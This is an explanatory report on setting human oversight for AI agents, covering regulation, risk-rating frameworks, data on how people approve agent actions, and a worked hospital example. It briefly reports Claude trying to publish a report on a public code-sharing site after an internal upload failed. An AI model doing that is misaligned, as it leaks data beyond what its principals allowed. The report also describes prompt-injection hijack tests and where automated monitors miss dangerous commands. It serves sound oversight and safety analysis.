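Existing regulators still have power over many uses of AI. The FDA can refuse to authorise a diagnostic agent, and the NRC can refuse to let a plant rely on an AI agent for safety, no matter who built the underlying model. These powers address much of the concern about AI in hospitals and power plants, but they do not extend to a developer's own experiments, which may involve more capable models with fewer safeguards than anything on sale.

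### Narrow models behind simple limits

Many AI systems fit the older procedures quite well. Suppose a plant uses a small neural network to save electricity by adjusting the flow of cooling water between 80 and 100 litres a second. The engineers have shown that every flow in this range is safe. They freeze the network after training and put a simple conventional limiter between it and the pump to block any request outside the range.

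This arrangement removes most of the difficulties. The network can change only one number, so its worst failure is easy to describe. Engineers don't need to know why it might request 300 litres a second, because the limiter handles every out-of-range request the same way. The limiter shares no software with the network and doesn't depend on an operator responding quickly. Retraining the network can't widen the permitted range. Engineers still need to check for sudden swings between 80 and 100 litres a second, which could wear out the pump even though each flow is safe on its own.

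The network's failure rate still matters because each unsafe request gives the limiter another chance to fail. Suppose the limiter fails independently on one request in 10,000.

| Unsafe requests from the network | Unsafe flows that get past the limiter |
|---|---|
| 100 a year | About one in 100 years |
| One every hour | Nearly one a year |
| Ten in total, after which the plant disconnects the network | A 0.1 per cent chance of even one |

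The plant can therefore manage without a reliable failure rate for the network if it counts unsafe requests and disconnects the network after a few.

Keeping an AI's output within a safe range does not by itself justify using it. Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limiter would be equally safe. Evidence is also needed that the network does something useful that simpler equipment can't do as well. Tighter limits make this harder to show because they leave the AI less room to improve on an ordinary controller.

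Engineers can give AI more freedom if they can check its work before using it. A model might propose 1,000 designs for a part, and conventional software could reject every design that fails a stress calculation. The model would be useful even if 999 of its designs were bad. In other cases, the benefit may outweigh a small remaining risk. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of AI that replaces workers who handle hazardous material in a *glove box*, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. The risk that the AI damages the cabinet may be negligible compared with the benefit of sparing workers the radiation dose.

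The same approach can work for a general-purpose model. If a model can only choose between five maintenance schedules that engineers have already approved, its worst choice is no worse than the worst of the five, however large and unpredictable the model is. This is harder when an agent can write its own emails or run its own code. A limiter can check whether 300 is more than 100 with a simple comparison, but checking whether an email is harmful depends on what the email means, and that may itself require AI.

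## Setting oversight for an AI agent

An organisation can't put a simple limiter in front of everything an AI agent does, so it has to decide which actions to allow, which to check and which to block. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to move appointments, order supplies and release routine drug orders. Regulators, researchers and AI companies have proposed several ways to set how closely people oversee such an agent. These methods differ mainly in whether they rate the model, the whole system, the user's role or each action.

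### Rating the model

The largest AI developers test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and promise stronger safeguards if it passes a threshold. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

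On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

Thresholds like these are a reasonable way to decide who may use a model, because the developer considers the worst misuse before granting access. They are much less useful to the hospital, because a model with no hacking ability can still release a drug to the wrong patient. The developer also sets the thresholds and judges its own model against them.

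### Rating the whole system

The European Union's AI Act places stricter duties on systems with "high-risk" uses, which include some in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. The Act's current rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The supplier must build suitable oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the customer to take, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state.

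Article 14 covers more of what matters than a scale of autonomy levels does, but it doesn't generally quantify "commensurate" oversight. It sets a number of reviewers for one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. For the hospital's agent, the article doesn't specify how many reviewers are needed or what share of errors they must catch.

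*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance that range from simple checklists to expensive measurements of whether the oversight works. A hospital could pass a checklist by having a stop button and a training slide about automation bias, but this would provide almost no evidence that its pharmacists are a safeguard. An inspector might measure the oversight, at greater cost, by planting wrong drug orders and counting how many the pharmacists catch.

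The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because technical standards were late. The National Law Review reported that the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. This later date would probably apply to the hospital's agent if its drug-ordering function makes it a medical device. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

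*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a more detailed rating. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how reversible its actions are, how many people a failure could affect, how sensitive its data are and whether harm could accumulate. The lowest tier needs only basic controls such as documentation and audit logs, and the middle tier adds others such as a kill switch. An agent goes in the top tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or is fully autonomous, and the recommended controls for that tier include validation by an outside party.

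Under the single-score rule, one dangerous score counts even if the other eleven are mild. The rule also makes the framework's averages redundant. Liu and colleagues say that averaging helps to separate the lower two tiers, but under their rules any score of 2 puts an agent in the middle tier, and an agent with only 1s has an average of 1. The rule will also put many agents in the top tier. Long-term memory scores 3, so an agent that remembers staff members' parking questions would be in the same tier as one that releases drugs.

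*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) bases the type of supervision on a system's risk. People monitor low-risk systems and step in when something looks wrong, while higher-risk systems need a person's judgement during the decision. This works reasonably well for a tool that makes one kind of decision. The hospital's agent makes many kinds, so a single rating would lead to either too much checking of its appointments or too little checking of its drug orders.

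### Choosing the user's role

The hospital can also decide how much the agent does on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
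| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only in specified situations, such as before a risky step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the user monitors it |

They argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy and do not have to increase it as the model becomes more capable. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. They also separate autonomy from *agency*, which depends on what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. The hospital can therefore limit the agent's autonomy by requiring it to ask before releasing a drug, or limit its agency by removing its ability to release drugs.

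Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating an agent's level. Like a J3016 level, a certificate would not show how much harm a mistake could do. One agent may also need different levels for different tasks. In a hospital, a clerk might only observe as the agent moves routine appointments, while a pharmacist might have to approve each drug order.

### Rating each action

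In May 2026 Singapore convened an international meeting on AI safety, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting report. They concluded that people can't approve every step of a long task, and recommended human decisions at defined points, depending on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. An organisation could relax these checks as an agent proves reliable, much as the FAA lets airlines with good records fly farther from an airport.

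Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives four reasons to require approval: the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, the agent is behaving unusually, or the user has set a boundary. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, similarly required the user to confirm actions with real consequences and to watch on sensitive sites such as email. It refused some high-risk tasks.

| What is rated | Example | What the rating helps to decide | What it leaves open |
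|---|---|---|---|
| The model | OpenAI's capability thresholds | Who may use it, and what it should refuse | The harm it could do in a particular job |
| The whole system | Article 14; Liu and colleagues; Kandikatla and Radeljić | Whether it needs trained overseers or outside validation | Which actions to check |
| The user's role | Feng and colleagues | When the agent must involve a person | How severe a mistake would be |
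| Each action | The group convened by Singapore | Which actions need approval | The combined effect of many actions |

The hospital can use all four, but only the action ratings tell a pharmacist what to check on a given morning.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Approval is useful only if people read what they approve. Much of the data on this comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Claude Code, an agent for programmers.

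Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

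Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that people are catching dangerous mistakes. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more help.

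The same study examined 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit. Involvement fell from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for the most complex. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to make these judgements. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test the result before using it, so the share of irreversible actions may be much larger for agents in a hospital.

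Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives stronger evidence about approval. Users accepted 97 per cent of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference does not prove that they check plans more carefully. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, so people in those sessions were not reviewing individual actions.

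Anthropic also had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding exercise. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

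Adding the testers to the automated check would have helped very little, because they caught six of the 116 commands it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. They worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a pharmacist who checks a few drug orders, but it is a good reason to measure the pharmacist's performance before relying on it.

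The evidence for the automated check has limits too. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, 72 scenarios were run ten times each to try to hijack its newest models with hidden instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded when auto mode was on. If all the attempts were independent, the formula for failure-free tests would put the success rate below about 0.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but the limit is closer to 4 per cent if repeating a scenario adds almost no information. In a separate test with deliberately difficult attacks, auto mode missed 7 per cent even after Anthropic had improved it.

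In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that automated checks are better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still get through, and wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following instructions in a trusted-looking software package to install a malicious one. He preferred keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

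Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August, and said in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That recommendation makes sense if they have only a few changes to review and enough time to understand them.

### An illustrative hospital agent

The figures in this example are invented. The hospital's agent takes 2,000 actions a day, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 4,000 minutes, which is the work of 8.3 full-time reviewers. The hospital therefore sorts the actions into three bands:

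| Band | Actions a day | Example | Oversight | Checking time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 1,800 (90%) | Moving a routine appointment | Logged | None |
| Costly to undo | 180 (9%) | Ordering supplies | One in ten checked afterwards | 36 minutes |
| Irreversible | 20 (1%) | Releasing a drug for immediate use | Approved first | 40 minutes |

The daily checking time falls from almost 67 hours to 76 minutes.

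Checking one supply order in ten will miss most mistakes. If the agent gets 0.1 per cent of its actions wrong, it will make about 66 mistakes a year in the middle band. A reviewer who notices 70 per cent of the mistakes in the sample will find only four or five of those 66. The sample is more useful for detecting a change in the agent. If an update raised the error rate to 1 per cent, the reviewer would find a mistake about every eight days instead of every 11 weeks.

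The irreversible actions need a stricter test. Suppose the agent's error rate is again 0.1 per cent, every error could kill a patient, and the pharmacist catches 70 per cent of the errors before approving the order. The number of harmful actions that get through each year is

20 × 365 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 2.2

If the hospital will tolerate only one a century, or 0.01 a year, this is about 220 times too many. A better reviewer helps, but not enough:

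| Who checks the 20 actions | Share of errors caught | Harmful actions a year | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 7.3 | 730 |
| Someone who performs like Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 6.3 | 630 |
| The pharmacist | 70% | 2.2 | 220 |
| Software that performs like auto mode in the same experiment | 89% | 0.8 | 80 |
| Two pharmacists whose mistakes are independent | 91% | 0.7 | 66 |
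| A nearly perfect reviewer | 99% | 0.07 | 7 |

To meet the limit, a reviewer could miss no more than one error in 730. Nothing in the trials of radiologists and drivers suggests that a person would be that reliable.

The hospital could instead look for a more reliable agent. If it kept the same pharmacist, the agent would have to make no more than one error in about 219,000 irreversible actions. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 657,000 test actions without an error, as many as the agent would perform in 90 years.

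The hospital therefore has to remove the permission or put an independent limit behind the agent. Having the agent draft each order for a pharmacist to release doesn't remove the permission, because the agent is still acting with human approval. Removing it means staff must prepare the orders themselves. Staff make mistakes too, so the hospital should measure how often. If they would cause more than 2.2 deaths a year doing the same work, the agent would be safer, even though it fails to meet the limit.

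An independent limit could be a conventional dispensing cabinet that blocks unsafe doses. If the cabinet detected every harmful order and failed once in 10,000 times, harmful releases would fall to about one every 4,600 years. But a cabinet that checks only doses can't detect that a normal dose is going to the wrong patient. If it detects 90 per cent of the harmful orders that the pharmacist misses, about 0.22 a year still get through, 22 times the limit. The hospital could restrict the agent to drugs and doses that would be safe for any patient on the ward, but this would make the agent less useful.

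### Actions in the wrong band

The calculation also depends on the hospital having sorted the actions correctly. An action that can be reversed in the software may still have irreversible effects. A clerk can restore a cancelled appointment with one click, but that does not help a patient who has already missed urgent dialysis.

Suppose six of the 1,800 supposedly reversible actions each day could actually cause irreversible harm. That is one in 300. Nobody approves them first, so they produce

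6 × 365 × 0.001 = 2.2

harmful actions a year, as many as get past the pharmacist among the 20 drug orders. If the hospital then took away the agent's permission to release drugs, it would still be 220 times over its limit. To stay within the limit, it could put no more than ten dangerous actions a year in the reversible band, out of 657,000.

A cautious hospital might require approval for 200 actions a day, including all the doubtful ones. Approvals would fill most of the pharmacist's working day, and the pharmacist would probably check each one less carefully. Even if the wider band included all six misclassified actions, the pharmacist would have to catch at least 54 per cent of the errors for patients to be safer than before. If the pharmacist caught only 35 per cent, about 6.2 harmful actions a year would get through, compared with 4.4 under the original bands.

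The hospital can make sorting easier by separating the agent's permissions. An account that can move only routine check-ups cannot cancel dialysis, no matter how the agent describes its action. Some distinctions still depend on context. In one case at Anthropic, when Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An upload may be harmless or a serious leak depending on its destination, so Anthropic's automated check now considers where the data are going. Anthropic reports that the check blocked this upload.

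### Small actions that add up

Many reversible actions can add up to a severe outcome, even if each one is in the right band. Suppose the agent reduces the hospital's regular order for a drug by 1 per cent each time some is left over. Staff could easily reverse any one reduction, so none of them needs approval. After 69 reductions, the order is about half its original size without anyone having approved the change, and the hospital may run out during an outbreak.

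Liu and colleagues include this kind of harm in their framework as "aggregation risk". A high score would put the agent in the top tier, but the hospital would still have to find out which actions could add up to harm. Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent for irreversible actions does not help identify them, because the company judged its customers' agents one action at a time and could not reconstruct longer sequences.

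The hospital can limit the total change as well as each action. For example, it could require approval before a drug order falls more than 10 per cent below last year's level. The agent would then have to stop before the eleventh reduction. The limit should cover the whole hospital, because ten agents could together cause a shortage even if each stayed within its own limits.

Staff can also review totals instead of individual actions. A weekly chart of drug stocks would show the decline much more clearly than a log of 12,600 reversible actions. Engineers at Google Cloud have suggested grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo them together. That would let the hospital restore the original order in one step, but it would not help a patient who had needed the drug in the meantime.

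These measures work only for totals that somebody has thought to track. To identify those totals, the hospital can start from the outcomes it fears, as aircraft engineers do, and work out which sequences of permitted actions could produce each one. A drug shortage is easy to foresee, but it is harder to foresee that harmless answers to different callers could together reveal a patient's diagnosis. If the hospital can't reliably limit such a build-up, it should remove one of the permissions that make it possible, even if each action is harmless on its own.
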